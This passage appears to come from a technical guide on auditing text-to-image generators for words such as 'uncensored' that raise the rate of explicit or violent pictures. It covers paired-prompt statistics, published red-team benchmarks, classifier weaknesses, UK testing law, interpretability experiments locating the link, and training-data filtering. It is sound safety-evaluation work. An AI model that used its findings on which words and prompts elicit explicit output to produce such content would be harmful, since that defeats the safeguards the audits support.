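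The detector makes mistakes too. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of sexual pictures (its sensitivity, $s$) and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others (its false-alarm rate, $f$). If the true share of sexual pictures is $p$, the flagged share is $q=sp+f(1-p)$, so

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The estimated share of explicit pictures is $(0.062-0.005)/0.895$, or about 6.4 per cent, with the word and $(0.008-0.005)/0.895$, or about 0.3 per cent, without it. About five of the eight pictures flagged without the word were probably false alarms. The corrected difference is 6.0 percentage points, with an interval of 2.3 to 9.7 points after accounting for the correlation between seeds.

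The ratio of the two shares is much less reliable than the difference. It rises from about 8 before the correction to 19 afterwards, and would be 55 if the false-alarm rate were 0.7 per cent instead of 0.5. The difference would still be 6.0 points. An auditor who reported only that the word made sexual pictures "19 times as likely" would be giving a figure that depends mostly on an uncertain estimate of a handful of false alarms.

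The correction also assumes that the detector's error rates are the same with and without the word. "Uncensored" might produce more swimwear, which a detector can mistake for nudity. If that raised the false-alarm rate to 3 per cent for pictures made with the word, the true share of those pictures with sexual content would be 3.7 per cent, not 6.4. People can check for this by reviewing pictures from both groups without knowing which prompts had the word.

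Now suppose the violence detector flags nine pictures with the word and seven without it, all in different pairs. The difference is 0.2 points, with an interval of about -0.6 to 1.0 even before correcting for repeated seeds. An increase of much more than a point is therefore unlikely, but the word could still have a smaller effect on violence. A combined count of sexual and violent pictures would still have shown a large increase, which would have hidden the result for violence.

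If none of 1,000 independent pictures is explicit, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 explicit pictures in every million.

### Published tests of other words and prompts

*Safe Latent Diffusion* reports the published test closest to this design, which put national adjectives before "body". The researchers generated 100 pictures per country with Stable Diffusion 1.4, keeping the seed and settings the same across countries. They counted only pictures in which NudeNet, an open detector of exposed body parts, found exposed genitals. "Japanese" led to nudity in over 75 per cent of pictures, compared with an average of 35 per cent across the 50 countries. "Asian" also stood out from the other terms.

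If exactly 75 of 100 pictures had shown nudity, the 95 per cent interval would be 66 to 82 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the researchers used only one base prompt, which already named a body, and they chose it because it was ambiguous. For "American", the pictures included charts comparing average bodies. The test shows that an adjective can determine which meaning of an ambiguous noun a generator depicts, but not that "Japanese" would lead to nudity in a picture of a violinist. The researchers also didn't test "body" alone, so the results can be used to compare adjectives but not to measure what each one adds.

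The researchers also looked for a cause in LAION-2B-en, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images. Of the 100 images closest to "japanese body" in CLIP's embedding space, 90 per cent showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22 per cent across the 50 countries. This fits the co-occurrence explanation, but the researchers used CLIP to select these images, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder, so an association in CLIP could have affected both the search results and the generated pictures.

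These results apply to a model from 2022. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, released later that year, the average rate for the same kind of prompt was 12 per cent, about a third of the earlier figure. Its developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data, but they had also switched to a different text encoder, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

The same paper introduced I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. The researchers searched a public gallery for 26 words and phrases, including "violence" and "nudity", and collected the prompts for up to 250 of the top pictures from each search. Some of these prompts seem harmless but still led to inappropriate pictures. The researchers generated ten pictures per prompt with each of two models from 2022. Classifiers marked 39 per cent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion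 1.4 as inappropriate, and 40 per cent of those from version 2.0.

Those rates are high partly because the researchers selected prompts through searches for inappropriate pictures. "Inappropriate" also covers hate, self-harm and illegal activity. For prompts from the sexual searches, the rate was 35 per cent with version 1.4 and 29 per cent with version 2.0, but a bloody picture from one of these prompts would also count. I2P has no matching prompts with one word removed, so its results can't show which word is responsible. The researchers saw no apparent connection between the most frequent words and inappropriate pictures, but a rarer word such as "uncensored" could still have an effect.

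*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models. It ran 3,270 of the I2P prompts on eight open models, making one picture per prompt. It also used its own set of 6,432 prompts that openly ask for risky content, making two pictures from each. The "explicit sexual" and "bloody" columns below give the percentage of these prompts for which at least one of the two pictures showed the content.

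| Model | Released | I2P, any inappropriate content | Explicit sexual requests | Bloody requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2022 | 33.6 | 97.6 | 67.6 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 28.6 | 70.7 | 82.3 |
| PixArt-alpha | 2023 | 33.4 | 20.8 | 91.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 32.1 | 83.4 | 92.7 |
| FLUX.1 | 2024 | 23.1 | 95.5 | 86.3 |
| Janus-Pro | 2025 | 57.4 | 97.4 | 87.4 |
| CogView4 | 2025 | 25.7 | 76.0 | 87.8 |
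| HiDream | 2025 | 22.4 | 78.1 | 94.6 |

The I2P problem evidently persisted after 2022. Two of the three models from 2025 did better than Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Janus-Pro did much worse. FLUX.1 fulfilled nearly all the explicit sexual requests but had one of the lowest I2P rates, so a model's ability to draw explicit content may not predict well how often it does so unasked. The I2P column combines sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content, and the classifiers behind it make substantial errors.

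PixArt-alpha fulfilled only a fifth of the explicit sexual requests but nine tenths of the bloody ones. The word list includes separate positive controls for sex and violence because of models like this.

The figures for open requests may favour some models. Zhang and colleagues first tried each prompt on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 and dropped those that didn't produce the intended content, so the set lacks prompts that only other models would have fulfilled. They also counted a prompt as risky if either of its two pictures was, which gives higher rates than counting each picture separately. If the two pictures were independent, PixArt-alpha's rate of 20.8 per cent of prompts would correspond to 11 per cent of pictures.

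Zhang and colleagues consider the I2P prompts unreliable for testing safety because many are unclear, so risky pictures may result from ambiguity and chance. But an audit of permission words has to use harmless or ambiguous prompts, because a prompt that openly asks for explicit pictures would produce them with or without the added word. Zhang and colleagues' own prompts are more useful as positive controls.

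None of the eight models dates from 2026. The press reports from that year about ChatGPT and Grok suggest that the broader problem persists, but they don't isolate the effect of a single word.

### Ways of scoring the pictures

A nudity detector such as NudeNet detects particular body parts, so the result depends on which parts count. *AEGIS* (2026), which compares defences against explicit output, reports 252 "nudity" detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a set of adversarial prompts. Of these, 130 were bellies, feet or armpits. Version 2.1 had 101 detections, 60 per cent fewer. If only genitals counted, as in the national-adjective test, the totals would be 14 for version 1.4 and 1 for version 2.1, a drop of 93 per cent. An auditor should choose the labels in advance and report each one separately.

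Other classifiers use CLIP's image embeddings. One, Q16, was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated from immoral to moral. Few of those photographs showed explicit nudity, so Q16 is bad at recognising it. LAION's classifier has the opposite weakness. Zhang and colleagues measured what percentage of risky pictures each method recognised. The last four rows of the table are for vision-language models, which accept a picture and a written question. In this test, they were given only a general definition of each category.

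| Method | Explicit sexual | Bloody | Weapons and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 10.5 | 88.5 | 79.2 |
| LAION's classifier | 97.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 97.4 | 91.9 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 91.4 | 88.1 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 90.6 | 90.5 | 86.4 |
| InternVL2.5, 32 billion | 98.8 | 94.7 | 82.6 |

An auditor using only LAION's classifier would miss nearly all the violence, and one using only Q16 would miss most of the explicit sexual pictures. *Safe Latent Diffusion* combined Q16 with NudeNet and counted a picture if either flagged it. This covers both kinds of content but doesn't separate them, and Q16 also flags many harmless pictures. The researchers estimated the combination's false-alarm rate on I2P at roughly 10 per cent, which is tolerable when 40 per cent of pictures are flagged. In the invented example, however, only about three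 of the 1,000 pictures made without the word were sexual, and the same rate would add about 100 false alarms.

When the generator also uses CLIP, a CLIP-based classifier might react to a style that CLIP associates with "uncensored", even if the picture shows nothing explicit, much as the safety filter blocked harmless swimsuit pictures. The auditor should therefore use at least one detector that doesn't depend on CLIP.

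Vision-language models recognised both sexual and violent pictures fairly well, and the larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL weren't consistently better than the smallest. Zhang and colleagues raised the smallest version's average across all 14 risk categories from 71.0 to 91.8 per cent by specifying which risky elements to look for in each picture. Most of that gain came from categories such as logos and illegal trade, while the score for explicit sexual pictures fell slightly, from 97.4 to 95.2 per cent. The method also requires knowing what a prompt is supposed to produce. In a paired-prompt test, the prompts are harmless and nobody knows in advance how the added word will change the pictures, so the scores with general definitions are more relevant.

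The auditor can still ask such a model specific questions, for example whether a picture shows an open wound, as long as the questions are the same for every picture. As with the classifiers for training images, the model should receive the picture without its accompanying text. The table also shows only how many risky pictures each method recognised. A model that answered "yes" to every question would score 100 per cent, so the auditor has to measure false alarms separately, on harmless pictures from the same generator.

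Human judgment is the standard for all these methods, but people also disagree with one another, especially about what counts as sexual or disturbing. Zhang and colleagues gave their reviewers detailed definitions and recruited them from different countries and cultures. In an audit, two people could score each picture independently, and a third could settle disagreements.

In the worked example, people could check all 70 flagged pictures, which would reveal most of the false alarms. For the unflagged pictures, it is better to sample mostly from those that scored just below the threshold. The detector would have missed only about seven sexual pictures among the 1,930 it left unflagged, and a random sample of 200 would have roughly an even chance of including none of them. An auditor could then easily conclude that the detector misses nothing. It is also better to measure sensitivity on a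 separate set of known explicit pictures, ideally ones that resemble the generator's output.

### Limits on what testers can view and create

Reviewing explicit pictures can be distressing. Zhang and colleagues accepted only adult volunteers in good physical and mental health, showed them examples of what to expect and let them withdraw at any time without penalty. Reviewers had a ten-minute break after every 30 minutes. Automatic scoring would also cut the number of pictures people see in the worked example from 2,000 to 270. Blurring pictures or removing colour may also help, but it can hide details that reviewers have to judge.

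Some pictures are illegal to create even for a test. In the United Kingdom it is a crime to create, possess or distribute sexual abuse images of children, including images made with AI, as the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms. In a House of Lords debate in November 2025, a speaker warned that testers could be prosecuted for illegal images they created during testing (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

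The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* could provide a solution, but it doesn't yet. Section 111, in force since 29 June 2026, allows the Secretary of State, a government minister, to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Testers could then check whether a system can produce illegal images, or investigate whether someone made or adapted it to do so. The offences covered include those on indecent images of children, extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults. The regulations can set conditions for testers, charge them fees and make it an offence to break the conditions. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government announcement, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

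Section 111 only gives the minister the power to create this defence. According to a government memorandum published by the UK Parliament, both Houses must approve the regulations under the draft affirmative procedure. Each tester then needs authorisation. The government doesn't appear to have made any such regulations yet, so auditors may not yet have a testing defence. The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a system adapted to produce abuse images of children, but the official text still listed it as not in force in August 2026. According to the factsheet, that offence is aimed at people who optimise models for this purpose, not at AI developers in general.

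These laws are a strong reason to keep children and real people out of the base prompts in a permission-word test. This lowers the risk but can't remove it, because the word being tested may add content that the prompt didn't request. The auditor needs legal advice before the first run, including on what to do if the model produces an apparently illegal picture. Automatic scoring spares reviewers from seeing such a picture, but the law covers creating these images as well as possessing them.

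## Finding which part of the system carries the link

The paired-prompt test can show that adding "uncensored" leads to more explicit pictures, but not which part of the system is responsible. An auditor needs to find out which part it is, because each repair affects only some of them. If a language model rewrites "uncensored" as a plain description of nudity, a repaired text encoder will still pass that description to the generator. If the generator has learned its own response to the word, it can keep producing explicit pictures as long as the word has a distinct embedding, even if that embedding is far from those of explicit descriptions.

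The auditor locates the link by changing one part of the system at a time and repeating the paired-prompt test. Most of these experiments need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can run them only on open models. Researchers have used these methods to study objects, colours, artistic styles and gender stereotypes, but apparently not permission words.

### Swapping the encoder

The most direct experiment is to replace the encoder and keep the generator. A generator can use only the kind of embeddings it was trained with, so the auditor can't connect T5 to a generator that was trained with CLIP. The auditor can instead use an altered copy of the original encoder, or train a new generator for each encoder, as Wang and colleagues did, though that takes far more compute.

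An encoder fine-tuned for safety, such as Safe-CLIP, is a poor choice here. It suppresses explicit content in general, so the number of explicit images would probably fall whichever part of the system carried the link. A more useful encoder would change only how "uncensored" is represented, so that the image model would still produce nudity for the positive control, "nude".

If the word's effect survives the swap, the generator is at least partly responsible, provided the new encoder really lacks the association. A drop is harder to interpret, because the old encoder may have placed "uncensored" near explicit descriptions, or the generator may have learned a response to the old embedding that the new one doesn't trigger. To distinguish these, the auditor can pair the original encoder with a different generator that can draw explicit pictures but whose training captions never contained the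 word. If "uncensored" still has an effect, the link must come from the encoder.

Studies of gender bias suggest that both the text encoder and the image generator can contribute to the link. *MoESD* (2024) found gender bias in the text embeddings of Stable Diffusion versions that use CLIP and of versions that use OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. *LightFair* (2025) compared the bias in Stable Diffusion's text embeddings with the bias in its pictures, and concluded that the encoder introduces the bias and the generator amplifies it. Guidance could cause some of the amplification, because it multiplies the effect of any difference in the text.

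### Dividing the effect between two parts

Suppose "uncensored" raises the share of sexual pictures by 6 percentage points, as in the earlier worked example. The auditor has the original encoder and a copy without the association. The auditor also has two generators, one trained on captions that include the word and one trained on the same images with the word deleted from their captions. Either generator works with either encoder. The table shows the increase in percentage points for each combination, again with invented numbers.

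| | Generator trained with the word | Generator trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Encoder without the association | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Replacing the encoder removes 4 points if the auditor does it first (6.0 to 2.0) and 3 points if the auditor has already replaced the generator (3.5 to 0.5), an average of 3.5. Replacing the generator removes 2.5 points if done first and 1.5 if done second, an average of 2. The 0.5 points that remain after both changes may be the effect of adding any adjective.

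The order makes a difference because the two parts interact:

$$6.0-3.5-2.0+0.5=1.0$$

This one point appears only when the original encoder and original generator are used together, so replacing either removes it. Averaging splits it equally between them only by convention. The table entries are more useful than the averages for choosing a repair. Repairing the encoder alone would leave 2 points, a third of the original effect, and retraining the generator alone would leave 3.5.

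These estimates need many pictures. With 1,000 independent pairs for each combination, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 2 to 6 points for the 4-point drop and from about -1.4 to 3.4 points for the interaction. Distinguishing an interaction of this size from zero would take nearly 6,000 pairs per combination.

### Replacing the word's embedding

A simpler experiment uses only one encoder. The auditor encodes "an uncensored photo of a violinist on a stage" and the same prompt with a neutral adjective in place of "uncensored", then gives the generator some embeddings from one prompt and the rest from the other. The two adjectives need the same number of tokens so that the positions line up. The results show which positions in the encoder's output carry the word's influence.

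With CLIP, replacing the embedding at "uncensored" may not be enough, because the embedding of the marker that ends the prompt also contains information from the word. Early versions of Stable Diffusion always use 77 positions and fill the unused ones with copies of this end marker, so a ten-token prompt has 66 of them. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that CLIP's text encoder lacks the mask that text models usually use to keep information from the prompt out of such padding. Dozens of embeddings may therefore still reflect "uncensored" after the auditor replaces the word's own.

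Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, showed this with the prompt "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion usually draws the glasses. The glasses remained when the researchers zeroed either the embedding of "glasses" or the end markers alone, but disappeared when they zeroed both. Either source was enough to produce the glasses, so an auditor who replaced one position at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

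Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, tested the end markers on a larger scale with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They replaced either the words or the end markers with zeros and measured how well the pictures matched the prompts. They used CLIPScore, which is the cosine similarity between picture and prompt, and BLIP-VQA, which is based on a second model's answers to questions about the picture.

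| Embeddings kept | CLIPScore | BLIP-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Words and end markers | 0.311 | 0.900 |
| End markers only | 0.300 | 0.747 |
| Words only | 0.241 | 0.539 |

The researchers also swapped the end markers between the two prompts in each of 3,000 pairs, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair". The pictures matched the prompt that supplied the end markers (0.276) better than the one that supplied the words (0.236). Some colours and textures still came from the words, perhaps because they didn't conflict with the shape set by the end markers. Like words for colour and texture, most permission words are adjectives, so their own embeddings could matter more than those of nouns.

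When Yi and colleagues lengthened the prompt, leaving room for fewer end markers, the markers had less influence. An auditor should therefore test both short and long prompts. Later work supports the basic finding, and *STEDiff* (2026) also reports that the end marker contains redundant information about the prompt.

The extra positions work differently in other models. *Padding Tone* (2025) studied padding in six models with 500 prompts and ten seeds per prompt. Ordinary padding had almost no effect in Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, but the end marker alone gave CLIPScores of 0.31 and 0.30, compared with 0.33 and 0.34 for the full prompts. In two models whose developers had trained the encoder for image generation, the padding itself contained much of the prompt's meaning.

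In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the encoder put little information into the padding, but the generator stored and used information there as it updated the text embeddings during generation. When the researchers kept only the padding throughout FLUX's generation, the pictures scored 0.22 against the prompt, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for a blank one. The auditor should therefore replace embeddings before generation begins, because the padding may hold information from the word once it starts.

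A permission word may also change what nearby nouns represent. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (*Follow the Flow*, 2025) generated pictures from the embeddings of one word or phrase at a time, with the rest of the prompt blanked out. Their main results are for FLUX, which relies mostly on T5. In 89 per cent of 15,950 pairs of items from the same prompt, the picture generated from one item's embeddings showed no sign of the other item. For instance, the embedding of "dog" in "a green dog" didn't produce a green dog.

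The exceptions often led to mistakes. In "a businesswoman on a runway", the embedding of "runway" produced a fashion runway, but with "businessman" it produced an airport. Kaplan and colleagues also collected 110 prompts in which the model misread an ambiguous word despite clear context. In 93 per cent of them, the mistake was already in the encoder's output. The researchers chose these prompts because the model misread them, so the figure doesn't apply to prompts in general. Their main set is mostly simple prompts about objects, and they warn that the results may not extend to abstract concepts, which would include "uncensored".

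For a permission word, the auditor can replace each group of positions separately and then in combination:

| Embeddings taken from the neutral prompt | Meaning if the word's effect disappears |
|---|---|
| The permission word | Its own embedding is necessary for the effect |
| The nouns after it | The word changed what the nouns represent |
| The end markers and padding | The summary of the prompt is necessary for the effect |
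| Several groups, but none alone | Different positions carry copies of the same information |

### Tracing the effect through the layers

Causal tracing is a way to find where inside a network a word has its effect. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, compared three runs of Stable Diffusion. The first run generated a picture normally. In the second, the researchers added random noise to the embedding of an important word, such as an artist's name, so that the picture no longer matched the prompt. In the third, they kept the noise but copied in one internal state from the first run. If the picture matched the prompt again, that state was enough to restore the word's effect.

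For "uncensored", a neutral adjective is a better replacement than noise, which gives the encoder an input unlike any real word. The auditor can then calculate the share of the effect that each state restores:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{neutral}}}{p_{\text{word}}-p_{\text{neutral}}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of explicit pictures in each run. For example, with invented figures of 6.4 per cent with the word, 0.4 per cent with the neutral adjective and 4.9 per cent after restoring one state, $R=0.75$. The values of $R$ for different states can add up to more than one, because the same information passes through many of them. Basu and colleagues measured the match between picture and text with CLIPScore, but an audit of permission words needs detectors that don't depend on CLIP.

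The only state in the text encoder that had a strong effect was the output of the first attention layer at the last token of the important word. This was true for objects, styles, colours and actions. In the generator, the states that mattered were spread over many of its 70 layers and differed between styles and objects.

The encoder result is compatible with the findings on end markers, because information has to leave the word's position before it can reach the end markers. Restoring the first layer lets later layers copy the information onward, whereas by the encoder's output it is already in many places.

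In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the single state in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 but not in SDXL, which uses two CLIP-type encoders, or DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They suggest that it arises only when a model's sole text encoder is a CLIP encoder. *Magnet* (2024) reports that even two CLIP encoders, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, have learned quite different representations. The auditor therefore has to repeat the tracing for each encoder.

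Restoring a state in the generator can also mislead, because that state had already received information from the encoder in the first run. Copying it therefore copies the encoder's contribution too. The test shows where the information passes through, which may not be where the model learned the association.

The 2024 study also introduced LocoGen, which gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers in the generator a different prompt from the rest. To find the layers responsible for a style, the researchers gave most layers a prompt naming the artist and a few layers only the word "painting". If the style vanished, it depended on those few layers. In SDXL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style and five others controlled objects. In DeepFloyd, the location varied with the prompt. For example, facts about the British monarch and the US president depended on different layers.

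To test a permission word such as "uncensored", the auditor would give "unpainted" to a few layers and "uncensored" to the others. If this produced fewer explicit pictures, it would show which layers use the word. The auditor could also change the prompt partway through generation. Yi and colleagues found that leaving the text out of the last 20 of 50 steps hardly altered the pictures, so most of a word's influence probably comes early.

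Another method shows how a prompt's meaning develops inside the encoder. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) generated pictures from the output of every fourth encoder layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP-type encoder, and in DeepFloyd. In DeepFloyd, common animals appeared as early as layer 8 of 24, but rare ones appeared mostly in the top layers. Early layers often represented the things in a prompt without the right relations between them. For example, a prompt for a cake on a cloud first produced a cake decorated with a cloud.

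This could show at which layer a noun settles the meaning of a permission word. If "uncensored railway timetable" produced nudity at the middle layers and an ordinary timetable at the last, the encoder would have resolved the ambiguity late. If the last layer still produced nudity, either the encoder would have failed to resolve the ambiguity or the generator itself would link the word to nudity. Pictures from the early layers are weak evidence because the generator was never trained on those layers' outputs.

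### What attention maps can miss

An attention map shows how much weight each region of the picture gives to a token. High weights for "uncensored" on a person's body wouldn't be enough to show that the word made the picture explicit, because a token can get a high weight without carrying any of the prompt's meaning. Yi and colleagues found that the marker at the start of the prompt received over 90 per cent of the weight in Stable Diffusion, although it comes before every word and so contains nothing from the prompt. The words and end markers shared the rest.

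Attention maps also show only the weights, which depend on the keys, and not the content, which comes from the values. When Yi and colleagues swapped only the keys of the end markers between two prompts, the pictures still matched the prompt that supplied the words (0.313, against 0.188 for the other). When they swapped only the values, the match with the other prompt rose to 0.263 and the match with the first fell to 0.254. The content of the pictures can therefore change a lot while the attention map stays nearly the same.

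A low attention weight on "uncensored" is poor evidence that the word has no influence, especially if the end markers carry that influence. A high weight in a region that shows nudity doesn't prove that the word caused it, either. Attention maps can suggest which layers and positions to test, but the auditor still has to replace the embeddings and count the explicit pictures that result.

### Splitting embeddings into features

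A sparse autoencoder breaks an embedding down into a small number of features from a large learned list. It approximates an embedding $h$ as

$$h\approx b+\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j f_j$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $f_j$ is a direction that represents one feature, and most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero. *Concept Steerers* (2025) trained one on the text embeddings used by Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 3,072 features, of which 32 could be active at a time. Because many generators share an encoder, the same autoencoder can serve several of them.

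Such features could help separate the encoder's contribution from the generator's. If "uncensored" activates the same features as explicit descriptions, and its effect disappears when the auditor sets those features to zero, the encoder is supplying the association. If the effect persists until the auditor removes a feature specific to "uncensored", the generator has probably learned what to draw for the word. An autoencoder only approximates the embeddings, so the auditor should also generate pictures from the approximated embeddings with nothing removed.

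Sexual and violent content need separate searches. Park, Lee and Shim (*Keep It CALM*, 2026) compared seven categories of unsafe terms, including these two, in the embedding space of a text encoder. The categories had about as little in common as unrelated harmless ones. A feature that explains why "uncensored" leads to nudity may therefore not help explain violent content.

Researchers disagree about whether removing a concept from the text embeddings is enough to keep it out of the pictures. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) argues that it is. Park and colleagues also correct the text embeddings, but they add a second correction inside the generator because unsafe content can still emerge there.

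For a permission word, the first view is true in one narrow sense. If every embedding were the same as for a neutral prompt, the picture would be the same too, whatever the generator had learned. But then a prompt for "unfiltered cider" would no longer produce cloudy cider. A repair that keeps the word's innocent meaning has to keep its embedding distinct, and the generator may still link that embedding to explicit pictures.

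### Comparing prompts before and after rewriting

The experiments so far start with the text that reaches the encoder, but a language model may already have rewritten that text, so it makes sense to check the rewriter first, using the prompts saved during the paired-prompt test. The auditor notes whether the rewriter kept the permission word and whether it added sexual or violent details. No published study seems to have done this for permission words.

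Reading the rewritten prompts isn't enough, because harmless wording can take on another meaning in a picture. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) studies offensive text inside generated images. It includes the example of "yellow fever", which names a disease in a hospital scene but can suggest a sexual preference beside people of a certain ethnicity. Automatic text filters missed such terms.

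The auditor should therefore generate pictures from several versions of each prompt:

| Prompt given to the generator | What a high explicit count would suggest |
|---|---|
| The user's words, including "uncensored" | The encoder or generator responds to the word |
| The rewritten prompt with "uncensored" deleted | The rewriter added explicit details |
| The rewritten prompt with the added explicit details deleted | The word still has an effect in a longer prompt |

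The auditor also needs to run the rewriter on the same prompts with "uncensored" removed, since it might add suggestive details to any portrait. Its output may vary between runs, so each prompt needs several rewrites. Comparing results with the rewriter on and off would not be enough, because rewriting also makes prompts longer, which can weaken the influence of a single word.

If the rewriter carries the link, its developer can change its instructions or retrain it without changing the image model. A link in the encoder or generator is riskier because a rewriter that drops "uncensored" can hide it, and Kumar and colleagues point out that people who run an open model themselves can skip the rewriting step.

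## Removing the link by changing the training data

If an image generator learned to draw nudity for "uncensored" from its captioned pictures, the developer can change the pictures or the captions and train it again. Retraining is expensive, so in practice developers make these changes before they train the next model. They have four main options:

| Change | How it weakens the link | Benefit | Cost |
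|---|---|---|---|
| Drop explicit images | The generator learns less about drawing them | Covers every word, including ones nobody listed | Removes many harmless pictures, especially of people |
| Drop captions with listed words | The generator never trains on the word | Needs only a text search | Removes harmless uses and leaves most explicit images |
| Replace alt-text with machine-written captions | The captions describe what is visible, so the word rarely appears | Covers permission words in general | Leaves the encoder's association in place |
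| Rebalance the data | The word also appears with harmless images | Teaches the generator a harmless response to the word | Works word by word |

Nobody seems to have tested any of these changes on permission words. The evidence comes from explicit pictures in general and from other words.

### Dropping explicit images

In 2022, OpenAI described how it had filtered the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train DALL-E 2. It trained classifiers for graphic violence and for sexual content, starting with a few hundred positive and negative examples of each. People then labelled more images to improve the classifiers. Labelling images that the classifiers had flagged reduced false alarms, and labelling images that resembled known misses helped them find more of the explicit ones. OpenAI set the thresholds to catch as much as possible, because it is easier to add something to a model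 later than to remove it. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the data, and most of what they removed was harmless.

To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The first generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it. OpenAI gave no figures, and prompts that ask for explicit content don't test how a model responds to permission words. But OpenAI also wanted the filters to prevent explicit pictures from "seemingly innocuous prompts".

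Filtering also affected the results for harmless prompts. For "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than women, while the one trained on filtered data produced almost exclusively men. OpenAI found that, after filtering, "woman" appeared 14 per cent less often in captions and "man" 6 per cent less often. It suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

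An auditor could do the same word count for permission words. In the invented collection used earlier, removing 95 per cent of explicit images would also remove 57 per cent of the captions containing "uncensored" but only 5 per cent of those containing "unfiltered".

Stability AI's first strict filter was also too broad. The company had trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on web images with little filtering. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it used LAION's safety classifier with a threshold of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is unsafe, according to the model card that Microsoft hosts. Founder Emad Mostaque told users that the company had to prevent either pictures of children or pornography, because a model that could produce both was too dangerous. Fortune (2022) reported that some users still accused the company of censorship.

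Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the strict filter had removed so many pictures of people that users had to work harder to generate them. For version 2.1, the company continued training version 2.0 with a looser filter. The final threshold was 0.98, so the filter removed only images that the classifier scored as almost certainly unsafe.

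People used the filtered versions far less for explicit pictures. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched Civitai, a site for sharing models and pictures, for three explicit terms. They found at least 179,345 results for Stable Diffusion 1.x and 128 for the filtered 2.x. They found at least 300,000 for SDXL, a 2023 model for which Stability AI appears to have resumed training on explicit images.

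Much of that gap reflects how few people used version 2. Civitai had about a hundred times as many fine-tuned models based on 1.x as on 2.x. The number of explicit models per harmless one fell much less, from 0.49 for 1.x to 0.20 for 2.x. But some users apparently abandoned version 2 because it was bad at generating nudity, so its low usage isn't an independent explanation.

Stability AI's filter also did little about violence. *Safe Latent Diffusion* reports that classifiers marked 44 per cent of Stable Diffusion 2.0's pictures as inappropriate on prompts collected through searches for violence. A developer who wants to weaken the links to both sexual and violent pictures has to filter the training data for both.

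### What developers report in 2025 and 2026

Developers still filter explicit images, but most publish few details. *MONET* (2026), which describes an open dataset, is one of the more informative accounts. The first filtering step removed 1.29 million images that weren't in LAION's cleaned release. The second used several detectors and removed every image that at least one of them flagged, another 1.19 million. Together, the two steps removed 2.1 per cent of the data and left 118.6 million images. A final check of the 100 images most similar to a small set of explicit ones found nothing harmful. Checking similar images is sensible, but such a small sample could easily miss explicit images of other kinds.

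*HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) covers data filtering in one sentence, which mentions a pretrained classifier that removes potentially inappropriate images. Kamachee and colleagues found even less information about ten popular families of open video models. Only two developers reported filtering explicit training data. Alibaba did so for Wan 2.1 in one sentence of a technical report, and the other developer did so in an email. People still use the Wan models disproportionately for explicit videos, so a developer's statement that it filtered the data is weak evidence that the filter worked.

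Removing too much data can also damage unrelated abilities. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of extra filters on a cleaned LAION collection, using criteria such as brightness and image shape rather than explicitness. The filters kept 43 per cent of 1.18 billion records, and the model's score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12. The developers decided not to use them. A filter for explicit images usually removes only a few per cent of the data, so its main harm is more likely to be a loss of particular subjects, such as women, than a general loss of quality.

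### Dropping captions that contain listed words

A blocklist of words takes less computation because it doesn't require an image classifier. In the invented collection, dropping every caption with "uncensored" would remove 12,000 explicit images and 8,000 harmless ones. Dropping every caption with "unfiltered" would remove 2,500 explicit images and 47,500 harmless ones. Even with both words blocked, more than 99 per cent of the collection's explicit images would remain, because their captions contain neither word. The generator could still learn to draw nudity from those images, and an encoder that places "uncensored" near "nude" could still cause it to do so when a prompt contains "uncensored".

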